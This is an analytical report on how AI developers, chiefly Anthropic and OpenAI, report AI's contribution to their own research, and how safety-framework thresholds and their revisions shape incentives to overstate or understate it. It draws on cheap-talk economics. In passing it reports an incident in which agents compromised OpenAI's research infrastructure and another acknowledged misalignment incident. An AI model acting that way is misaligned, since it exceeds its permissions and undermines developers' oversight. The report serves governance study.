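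In the audit, Redwood Research also noted that Amodei had an incentive to imply that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. But it guessed that he had only a vague idea of the number when he gave the range of 70 to 90%, and expressed it in a way that exaggerated it. Redwood was more worried about his failure to correct the record than about the forecast, because Anthropic's plans for reducing catastrophic risk depend partly on people trusting what the company says about AI. It recommended that Anthropic put the figure in a system card, with a definition, because more people check what goes into those.

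Redwood expected AI's share of merged code to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast. In May 2026, fourteen months after it, Anthropic's own count was "more than 80%". Because that count has gaps, the true share may already have passed 90%, but the company had not published a number showing this.

### Why code share is popular and why it is weak evidence

Code share appeals to a spokesperson because a company can calculate it from its own records and publish it without revealing anything about its research methods. It is also easy to misread in the company's favour. Someone who hears that AI writes 90% of the code may reason that people now do only a tenth of the work, and so must be ten times as productive. The company never has to make that claim itself, which would be very hard to defend.

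A high AI code share can accompany a much smaller gain in the value of a team's code. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines of useful code a week by hand. AI now writes half of those lines, plus 400 lines of small tools and charts that nobody would have bothered to make before. AI therefore writes 450 of the 500 lines, or 90%. If each extra line is worth a tenth as much as an ordinary one, the value of the team's weekly code has risen by 40%, from 100 to 140.

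Redwood Research used this kind of reasoning to guess that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the company's code. A commenter objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so such a small gain would mean that quality had fallen a long way. The commenter would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold. But well-written code can still matter little, as with the charts in the example. Kwa later estimated an uplift of about 2.5, between the two guesses, for a period when AI was writing most of Anthropic's merged code.

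Even valuable code has to pass review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data on 718 companies from an engineering analytics platform to compare changes at companies that had just adopted AI coding tools with changes at companies that had not yet adopted them. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the companies' output of finished software did not rise as much. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Anthropic has also reported that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

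Code share also becomes less informative as it rises. It cannot go above 100%, so a company already at 90% can report a gain of at most ten points, however much its tools improve.

Pressure on staff can push the figure up even if the tools don't improve. Meta set a 2026 target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they commit. Such a target gives engineers a reason to use AI even for tasks they could do faster by hand, which can raise AI's share of the code while slowing the work. The machine learning engineer Han-Chung Lee, as summarised by The Next Web, distrusts companies' internal productivity numbers because staff typically produce them to meet adoption targets that nobody can independently audit.

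AI developers have further reasons to encourage heavy use of their own tools. Staff need to learn what the tools can do, and they can find faults before customers do. Redwood Research raised both as possible reasons for a high share of AI-written code at Anthropic, but did not claim to know how much they contributed. Anthropic says it does not reward people for lines of code, but a company that doesn't care how much code its engineers produce may still want them to use Claude to write it.

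### OpenAI's automated research intern

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, noted that OpenAI had that day completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. The title of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* indicates that the company also planned to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power. The timing suggests a fundraising motive, since investors asked to finance that spending would naturally want to hear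 that the company's AI might soon do research by itself.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result itself.

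The most quotable number in the announcement was that OpenAI's research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. This measures how long agents run, and an agent can run all night without finding anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

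Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded more often in July than in January at tasks of several lengths, measured by how long a person would need to do them. It also reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

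The target therefore appears to have been met under OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction. However, the definition extends to tasks lasting days, while the figure on interventions covers tasks lasting hours. This does not establish a particular research speedup. OpenAI wrote that its overall pace of progress would probably not increase as fast as these measures, and that the record number of experiments per researcher coincided with large growth in its computing power. It also reported that agents still do very little high-level planning.

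Altman had chosen September as the deadline almost a year earlier, so OpenAI would have had reason to publish the announcement around then whatever else had happened. Without that context, the date could easily arouse suspicion. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* pointed out that the announcement came a day after the company acknowledged another incident of misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions.

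### Are warnings of self-improvement a form of marketing?

*When AI builds itself* contained some of the largest figures any developer has published, including the eightfold increase in code, but its stated purpose was to warn. Anthropic wrote that AI might become able to design and build its own successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and that this could increase the risk of humans losing control. A warning like this also describes a very powerful product. Anthropic argued, for example, that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, "because each employee will sit atop a pyramid of agents". It made this claim to show how much today's AI could change the economy, but the same claim would work equally well in sales material.

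Critics suggested a commercial motive. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that the essay appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Two months earlier the company had declined to release its Mythos model publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, and sceptics saw a pattern. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", said Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who believes Amodei wants to continue at full speed. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's questions about the criticism.

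Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have "the option" of a pause, and that it expected to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Some of the dispute is about a stronger proposal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause. The means of verifying a slowdown do not yet exist. Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero, and if he is right, Anthropic gives up very little by proposing it. The proposal is then weak evidence of sincerity, although a company that sincerely feared being overtaken by less careful rivals might well propose the same thing.

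A common reply to the critics is that a company interested only in selling shares would avoid telling governments that its product may be dangerous. Such warnings invite regulation, and plaintiffs can quote them in court as proof that the company knew of the risk. Statements to investors also carry legal liability. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank, treated the essay as a significant report and described a Commerce Department order for Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. The order shows how much a company can lose when its models alarm a government. The department cited only undefined national security concerns, so the order is not evidence that the essay played a part.

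A weakness of this reply is that regulation does not hurt every company equally. The sceptics in Stokel-Walker's article think Anthropic may want to draw regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while it continues to race ahead. Rules that bind all the leading developers could leave Anthropic's position among them unchanged, whereas rules for Anthropic alone could weaken it. The Commerce Department's order was closer to the second kind.

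Another reply is that the warning was at least partly right. In November METR found that the pace of capability progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) was unconvinced, noting that Anthropic had commissioned the assessment, had redacted the most useful evidence, and was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also argued that benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that progress on these need not carry over to the rest of research. He described a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers. The human researchers who graded the results found that the agents did not recognise when an approach had failed.

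The study is a reason to doubt that those agents could have run a research programme alone. However, Anthropic had said in June that its models still had large gaps in judgement about which goals to pursue. METR's finding concerns models and people working together, so the acceleration can be real even if AI is still a poor independent researcher.

METR's finding makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the acceleration to sell shares. It doesn't show why the company publicised the acceleration in June, because companies can make true claims for commercial reasons. Amodei's bold forecasts in March 2025, more than a year before the filing, are also weak evidence against a commercial motive. He may have believed them, but private companies raise money too.

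Internal documents would be better evidence, but outsiders don't have them. If Anthropic bases its budgets and hiring plans on the same research speedup it describes in public, its executives probably believe the figure. If it bases them on a much smaller speedup, the public figure looks like marketing. The date of the essay's first draft would help show whether the share sale affected its timing.

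Outsiders can observe how a company corrects its mistakes. A company that wanted the public to know AI's contribution would correct overstatements and understatements at about the same speed. Amodei qualified his 90% claim only when Benioff pressed him, and Anthropic took about eight more months to publish a defined and lower figure. This is consistent with a company being slow to correct flattering errors, but one case is not enough to rule out ordinary carelessness.

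Outsiders can also look for actions by a company that set back its own work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped a type of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. This suggests that the company takes the dangers seriously, though it was reacting to an incident and not to an estimate of research speedup. Such restrictions can also slow research less than they appear to. In August, OpenAI imposed further security rules on its Astra model, and the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. By OpenAI's own calculation, its researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

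## What it costs a developer to report crossing a research-automation threshold

A high estimate of AI's contribution helps a developer with investors, customers and recruits, but it can also mean that the developer has reached a threshold in its own safety framework. The strength of the incentive to understate the contribution depends on what the developer has promised to do after crossing the threshold. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Since February 2026 it has promised considerably less, and in November it reported, in a document it was using to sell shares, that it had met its research-automation threshold.

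### Two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the threshold. The policy took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. One way to cross the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. AI that did all their work for four times what the people cost would therefore count.

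The other way to cross the threshold is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

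A company could meet the second test long before the first, because people might still choose the goals and throw out the bad ideas while AI doubled the pace. This seems to be roughly Anthropic's position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company does not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to replacing its researchers. The company also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the second test. The next day, November 10, it told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold, citing its general pace of progress and the models it expected to build. These statements are compatible because the judgment was about one model, while the statement to shareholders was about where the company's research is heading.

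### From one junior researcher to the whole research staff

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and has redefined it several times since.

| Version | In force from | What counted as a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: fully automating entry-level AI research work. Upper level: dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Wording included compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
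| 3.1 | April 2026 | Replacing all research scientists and engineers, or doubling the pace expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same replacement test, or doubling both that expected pace and the fastest extended pace seen without such help |

Effective scaling, in the 2025 version, combines growth in training compute with improvements in methods, so the upper level was an early form of today's second test. The lower level was much easier to reach than anything in the current policy, because replacing one junior researcher is easier than replacing the whole staff.

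On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research-automation threshold, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy, and the new one dropped that threshold.

Anthropic gained less from retiring the lower level than these dates might lead a reasonable sceptic to suspect. If a model had crossed that level, the company would have had to write a case identifying the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. Version 3 still requires most of this work, since Anthropic has to analyse risks of this kind in a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it reports a crossing.

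### Was the April rewording a clarification?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic, readers could have taken this to mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. The company had meant the first, and it rewrote the passage in April to make that clear. It described the change as a minor update that did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

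Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends heavily on which reading applies. If doubling productivity were enough, the staff survey for Opus 4.6, with a median estimate of twofold, would have put the company at the threshold in February. The fourfold estimate in the Mythos Preview survey, which Anthropic published in the same month as the rewording, would have put it well past. Doubling the pace of capability progress is much harder, and most published estimates are that researchers would need to be 4 to 10 times as productive to achieve it.

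Anthropic's explanation is convincing on this point. "AI progress" is an odd way to describe researchers' productivity, and Anthropic could hardly have expected many readers to take it that way. But the company also changed what it would compare the new pace with, and that change has attracted less attention than the productivity question.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compares progress with the pace the company would expect today without significant help from AI, instead of the pace from 2018 to 2024. Outsiders can try to estimate the historical pace, but nobody can observe the hypothetical one, and Anthropic has by far the best data for estimating it. The new comparison isolates AI's effect better, because a company could outpace 2018–2024 without any automation just by buying more chips. It also makes the threshold harder to reach if progress without AI's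 help would now be faster than it was then. In the current version's changelog, Anthropic acknowledges that the April redefinition "involves some substantive changes", though it still describes the revisions as mostly clarifications.

### The July revision

In July Anthropic decided that a developer has not crossed the threshold if its models are improving no faster than before, even if they keep that pace only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

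Suppose a developer's models gained at most 10 points a year on some index before AI gave much help. The easy improvements have since run out, so the models would now gain 6 points a year without AI, but they gain 12 with it. AI has therefore doubled the pace, which would satisfy the comparison in the April version. The July version would also require a gain of 20 points a year, twice the old record, so 12 would not be enough.

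Anthropic also tightened its requirement about future acceleration. Since July, the condition has been that greater acceleration seems likely, whereas in April it was only that a continuing trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

Both changes make a crossing harder to reach. Anthropic's reason is that it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. If AI's help is only cancelling out a slowdown, progress may continue at its present rate. This reasoning is sound for the danger of runaway progress but weaker for other dangers of automated research. The developer in the example gets half of its progress from AI, and its staff may be losing track of what their AI systems are doing, even though its overall pace is close to the old record.

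The revision took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's August assessment covered its models as of a week later. METR later thought that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold, so the exact wording could have affected the result. Anthropic disclosed the change in a section near the beginning of its *Risk Report* (2026), and it publishes marked-up comparisons of most successive versions of its policy.

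A developer can openly postpone a crossing by revising its policy to raise the threshold slightly whenever its models get close, giving a sensible reason each time. Every figure it publishes may still be accurate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it and make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect most of its directors.

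Anthropic could largely settle whether the revision postponed a threshold crossing by applying the April wording and the new wording to the same data. If its July models fell below the threshold under both, the revision did not postpone anything. If they had crossed it under the April wording, readers could decide whether the reason for the change was good enough.

### What a crossing obliges Anthropic to do

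The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed even more than its definition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under such a rule, a company that finds its model has crossed the threshold may have to stop its most valuable work.

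In version 3, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It explained that if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

The recommendations for developers that cross the research-automation threshold are very demanding. A developer should be able to make a strong case that neither attackers backed by the most powerful states nor malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. It should also be able to show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

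Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for threats, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. According to a footnote, these plans summarise commitments made elsewhere and add no new ones. Some of the work began long before November, and the company had launched the security research projects by April. Anthropic would therefore bear most of these costs whatever it concluded about the threshold.

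A crossing does add some obligations, the most definite of which is external review. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses this threshold. When a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, at least one outside body must review the private version and publish its comments. Anthropic has already accepted part of this review voluntarily. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the August report, although Anthropic had not reported a crossing. The compulsory review would cover the whole report.

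Anthropic would also have to discuss, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. A company with inadequate protection against the most capable states would have to admit that it had crossed the threshold without the safeguards it recommends for every developer. This admission would not delay any product, but it might be more embarrassing than the review. If Anthropic justified continuing largely by arguing that other developers were creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust would both have to approve the report.

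The most burdensome obligation is delay, which now applies in two situations. First, if Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, it must delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case and its own precautions are worse than theirs.

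The two conditions will rarely hold together. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, so clear evidence that nobody else is close would be hard to get, and a single reckless competitor is enough to make the second condition fail. The first condition also gives a company that wants to avoid a delay an incentive to be pessimistic about its lead, even if it reports its speedup honestly.

Suppose a delay would cost Anthropic $10 billion. If crossing the threshold made that delay certain, the company would have a very strong reason to find that it had not crossed. If crossing led to a delay only 5% of the time, the expected cost would be $500 million. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 10, the company planned to sell about 801 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, for a total of $56 billion to $63 billion. The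 expected cost of delay would therefore be less than 1% of the sum it was raising. The $10 billion and the 5% are only illustrations, but they show why version 3 probably greatly weakened the pressure to understate AI's contribution.

The way Anthropic reported its crossing may have further reduced the burden of reporting it. The rule on external review applies to a model that crosses the threshold, but the November determination was about models that did not yet exist, so it may not have triggered a compulsory review. The commitment to delay does extend to models that Anthropic will imminently develop, but only if the company is clearly ahead. As of the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

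### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be OpenAI achieving a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

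OpenAI must have strong security controls at the High level. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate, which is a heavier consequence than any Anthropic now faces for crossing its threshold. But the Critical level is also harder to reach. A developer whose pace had doubled could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far short of the fivefold pace that OpenAI gives as a sign of the Critical level. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

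Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches the lower level when its use in AI development has substantially sped up progress compared with the past. It reaches the higher level when it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at a comparable cost. Each level calls for stronger security, and the company reviews the case for safety before it deploys a model that has reached one. The framework doesn't quantify "substantially", so Google DeepMind has more freedom than Anthropic to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and less need to revise the framework's text.

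In August 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5 had not reached its High level for self-improvement. That November, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's levels for AI research. Both findings predate the rapid progress of 2026, so they are weak evidence about either company's current models.

The definitions also affect which public boasts a developer can make without implying that it has crossed a threshold. Google's chief executive could tell cloud customers that AI generated 75% of the company's new code because neither level depends on code share. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. The title was impressive, but an intern ranks below a mid-career engineer, so it didn't imply that OpenAI had reached the High level. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the title for this reason. The comparison is also rather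 loose, since thousands of copies of an intern might help a researcher more than one good engineer would.

### Lawsuits, regulators and lost allies

Some of the drawbacks of reporting a crossing come from outside the frameworks. On November 12, 2026, two days after Anthropic's filing, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

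For plaintiffs like these, a company's report that it had crossed a threshold would be more useful than an executive's remark in an interview that AI could be dangerous, which may be speculation. The report would show that the company had examined its own data and found that it had passed a threshold it set for safety reasons. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to make such findings rarely and word them vaguely. But the plaintiffs sued five developers together, so a company that publishes nothing cannot count on avoiding a lawsuit.

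The threat from regulators is harder to assess. GovAI points out that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on voluntary frameworks, and a developer may hesitate to report a crossing if it expects officials to attach new duties to the finding. The order cutting off foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models showed how much a government can harm one company. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, and a chief executive who wants rules for the whole industry can use a reported crossing as evidence that they are urgent.

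Anthropic also drew criticism in the days after it reported the crossing. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. It also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute objected to the race, not the disclosure, but a rival that was moving just as fast and had reported nothing would have given critics less to cite. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a company losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it.

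Investors may well have found the same news encouraging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's original filing as making AI-driven AI research the core of its business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. To a shareholder who accepted that plan, crossing the threshold meant the plan was working. The share sale went ahead, and by November 28 Nolan was describing Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. The disclosure evidently did not deter investors, though this doesn't show whether it raised or lowered the price.

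### The dilemma of costly thresholds

A threshold in a developer's safety framework is only useful if crossing it makes the developer do something it would otherwise have avoided. But the more the developer has to do, the more reason it has to conclude that it has not crossed. The same problem arises with depression among airline pilots. If pilots lose their licence when they report it, some will hide it and keep flying. If reporting has no consequences, pilots will be more honest, but those with depression will still be flying.

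The problem is worse for research automation than for many other thresholds because the estimates are so uncertain. A pilot usually knows about the symptoms, but Anthropic's staff may not know whether the company has crossed the threshold, so they could choose the convenient answer without believing they were being dishonest.

Anthropic's history fits the dilemma fairly well. When crossing a threshold could still lead to a pause, the company never reported crossing the one for AI research. Nine months after it removed the general commitment to pause, it reported that it had met that threshold. It may have been more candid because it had less to lose by reporting. But its models also improved very quickly over those months, which alone could explain the change, so the timing is only weak evidence of this.

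A threshold still has some use when crossing it has no consequences for the company, because governments and other developers can act on an honest report even if the company does not. But the report does little good if nobody else is prepared to act. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants most such measures to apply across the industry. If its competitors reason the same way, every developer could report a crossing truthfully and none would slow down.

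Replacing one large step with several smaller ones could soften the dilemma. With a single threshold at 2, a company that moves its estimate from 2.05 to 1.95 avoids all the consequences of crossing it. If there were thresholds at 1.5, 2 and 3, each adding a moderate amount of monitoring or security, the company would avoid much less by making the same adjustment. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it had not done so by version 3.4.

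Another way is to have someone other than the company that bears the cost decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Outside reviewers can make part of that judgment if they see enough evidence. A company can also promise to adopt a safeguard before it knows whether it has crossed the threshold, so that it gains nothing by finding that it has not.

### Evidence against simple understatement

Anthropic already made one promise of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it found that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force, but published the report anyway. A company that cared only about avoiding the burdens of a crossing would have relied on that finding and skipped the report. Anthropic explained that it did not want to depend solely on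 such subjective judgements, which is a good reason to prepare early. But a sabotage report is far less of a burden than a pause, so this case shows that the company would accept a moderate burden, but not how it would behave if the burden were large.

The November determination is stronger evidence. Anthropic relied on its expectation of a doubling, although it could have made a respectable argument for waiting until finished models showed one, which would have postponed the crossing for months. Zinner points out that this matters for safety because by the time faster progress is visible in benchmark results, the research that produced it is already over. A company that wanted to understate AI's contribution as much as possible would not have kept the word "expect" in its policy or relied on it.

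Anthropic may have had other motives for the disclosure. A company selling shares has legal reasons to tell buyers about known risks, and METR had published its disagreement with Anthropic only five days earlier. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. If Anthropic had wanted to reach as many people as possible, it could easily have told them more directly.

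Anthropic's changes to its own oversight have also been mixed. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand external reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes a convenient estimate harder to defend. In July it narrowed access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200. Anthropic said the change was meant to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew, but it also means fewer employees can notice when a published figure is lower than the private evidence suggests.

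## What economics predicts when one claim reaches two opposed audiences

Anthropic's November filing reached both investors, who had reason to welcome rapid AI research, and safety reviewers, who had reason to worry about it. Economic theory suggests that such opposite pressures sometimes cancel out and leave an honest figure, but only if both audiences act on the same claim and the developer's gains and losses are the right size.

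### A public claim can be more credible than a private one

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if it takes no money or effort to make, does not bind the speaker and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still be informative. A taxi driver believes a passenger who names a destination, because the passenger would gain nothing by naming the wrong one. But a buyer learns nothing about a car from a salesman who praises every car on the lot. An executive's remark that AI has doubled the speed of research is close to cheap talk, since outsiders can't see the data behind it.

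*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows something that two listeners do not. Each listener chooses between two actions, and the speaker cares about both choices. In the model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private would also be honest with both in public. But a speaker who would lie to each listener in private may still tell the truth in public.

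Suppose a developer knows whether AI has made its research fast or left it slow, and nobody else can find out for now. An investor who believes the research is fast will pay more for the developer's shares, while a regulator who believes it will demand expensive safeguards. The invented payoffs below show, in billions of dollars, what the developer gains or loses by claiming to be fast instead of slow.

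| The truth | Gain from the investor | Cost from the regulator | Net result of claiming "fast" in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Slow | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The slow developer gains less from the investor because its results will eventually disappoint, which will make it harder to raise more money.

In private, the developer would always claim to be fast to the investor and slow to the regulator, so neither would learn anything. But if it must make one public statement to both, a fast developer gains 4 by telling the truth and a slow one would lose 3 by exaggerating. Both kinds of developer therefore do best by being honest, and both listeners can believe them. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. Their examples include a company that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not.

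The public statement is credible only because fast and slow developers have different best choices. Incentives in both directions are not enough on their own. If the investor's belief were worth 10 to a slow developer as well, both kinds would claim in public to be fast, and the claim would again be uninformative.

Honest reporting also depends on how much the regulator's safeguards cost the developer. In this example, developers do best by reporting honestly if the safeguards cost between 3 and 10. If they cost only 2, a slow developer gains 1 by exaggerating its speed. If they cost 12, a fast developer loses 2 by admitting its speed, so it claims to be slow. When Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with lighter obligations, it weakened its reason to understate AI's contribution, but also a possible restraint on overstating it.

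A second audience can also destroy credibility that a speaker would have with the first audience alone. Suppose a slow developer would be honest with investors in private because they would quickly catch and punish any exaggeration. If the safeguards cost 12, a fast developer would still hide its speed in public, and investors would lose information they could have had in a private meeting. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*.

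Even a developer that could make a credible public statement may prefer to say nothing. If investors already assume its research is fast and regulators assume it is slow, a fast developer that stays silent collects 10 from investors and pays nothing for safeguards. If it told the truth, it would be left with 4. Farrell and Gibbons give the similar example of a boss who has two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate would leave if she knew she would lose, so the boss can keep both by staying "inscrutable".

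Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that participants conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest communication, and that adding a second audience changed what they communicated. But the theory is more complicated when the speaker's information can take more than two values, as a research speedup can. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) extended the model to three kinds of speaker and found cases where the speaker could convey information to both listeners in private but could make no credible public statement. This is impossible in Farrell and Gibbons's simpler model.

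### How two true figures escape the discipline

Unlike the developer in the example, who has to give the investor and the regulator the same answer, a real developer can report a different quantity to each. If an eightfold increase in code can mean that capabilities progress only 1.4 times as fast, the developer can stress the first figure to customers and investors and the second in its safety documents, and both can be true.

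This lets the developer keep the investor's 10 without paying for the regulator's safeguards. A slow developer could do the same and keep its 3. Since both kinds of developer benefit, careful listeners would learn very little from either figure, and less careful ones would be misled. Publishing both figures does not solve the problem if investors look only at the first and regulators only at the second.

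Farrell and Gibbons discuss a similar choice in accounting. When prices are rising, a company that treats its newest inventory as sold first reports higher costs and lower profits than one that treats its oldest inventory as sold first. Both methods are legitimate, and the first usually means a lower tax bill, so many economists were puzzled that companies were reluctant to switch to it during the inflation of the 1970s. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that companies wanted to show investors high profits, and that investors and the tax authority both saw the same reported figure. If a company could have reported a different profit to each, it could have lowered its tax bill and still impressed investors.

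AI developers have more of that freedom. They can give up some of it by reporting the same quantity to every audience, for the same period and with the same baseline. Investors and safety reviewers would then see the same figures, whether those figures are used for sales or for the safety framework.

### When silence counts as bad news

Developers can also support a claim with evidence that others can check. They then cannot lie, but they can still stay silent. Economists have a well-known argument that silence should not help them much. Suppose four developers have research speedups of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3, each can prove its figure at no cost, and investors favour higher figures. If all four stay silent, investors assume the average, about 1.9, so the developer at 3 gains by proving its figure. The average for the other three is then about 1.6, so the developer at 2 gains by doing the same,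 and then so does the one at 1.5. Investors can work out that the last silent developer has the lowest figure.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to regulators who prefer low figures. The developer with a speedup of 1.2 discloses first, and regulators eventually infer from silence that a developer's speedup is very high. A silent developer would then face the worst combination, since investors would assume its speedup is low and regulators would assume it is high.

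CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* observes that, in practice, firms do not disclose everything relevant to their value, and that defendants and politicians often keep quiet too. It argues that silence can be safer when the speaker does not know what the audience wants. A developer may well be unsure whether a new government will reward fast AI research or try to slow it.

Secrecy towards rivals weakens the argument further because it gives developers an innocent reason to stay silent. Suppose half of the silent developers have the lowest speedup, 1.2, and the other half never discuss their research and average 1.9. Investors should then assume about 1.55 for any silent developer. A developer at 1.5 now does slightly better by staying silent, although it would have disclosed its figure if nobody had a legitimate reason for secrecy. Anthropic's redactions, which it says protect its methods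 from competitors, create the same difficulty.

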